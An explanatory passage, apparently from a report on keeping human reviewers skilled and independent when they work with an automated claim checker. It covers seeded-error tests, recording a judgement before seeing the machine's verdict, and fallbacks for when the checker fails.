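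Tracking how often people practice is important too. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots were doing so.

Seeding errors among true claims can measure whether the practice works. Gan and Gan recommend testing people with the checker, people without it, and the checker alone. If people with the checker do worse than the other two results predict, they may be deferring to it, or they and the checker may rely on overlapping evidence. A small test, such as one with 100 false and 100 true claims, can identify a team far below its target, but not a small loss of skill from one month to the next.

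Ghanem also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's verdict. The experiments on making people think first support this indirectly, but Ghanem treats its effect on reviewers' independence as a hypothesis. It takes extra time, so it suits an audit better than full review. In the example above, the 500 audited claims could also serve as practice if the auditors didn't see the checker's verdicts. The sample contains only about one real fabrication, so the organisation might add 25 seeded ones to keep the auditors alert and measure how many they miss.

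An organisation doesn't always need people who can take over when its automated checker fails. Gan and Gan note that it could use a second checker, delay decisions or suspend the service until the first checker works again. Most reports, unlike air traffic control decisions, can wait a few days.
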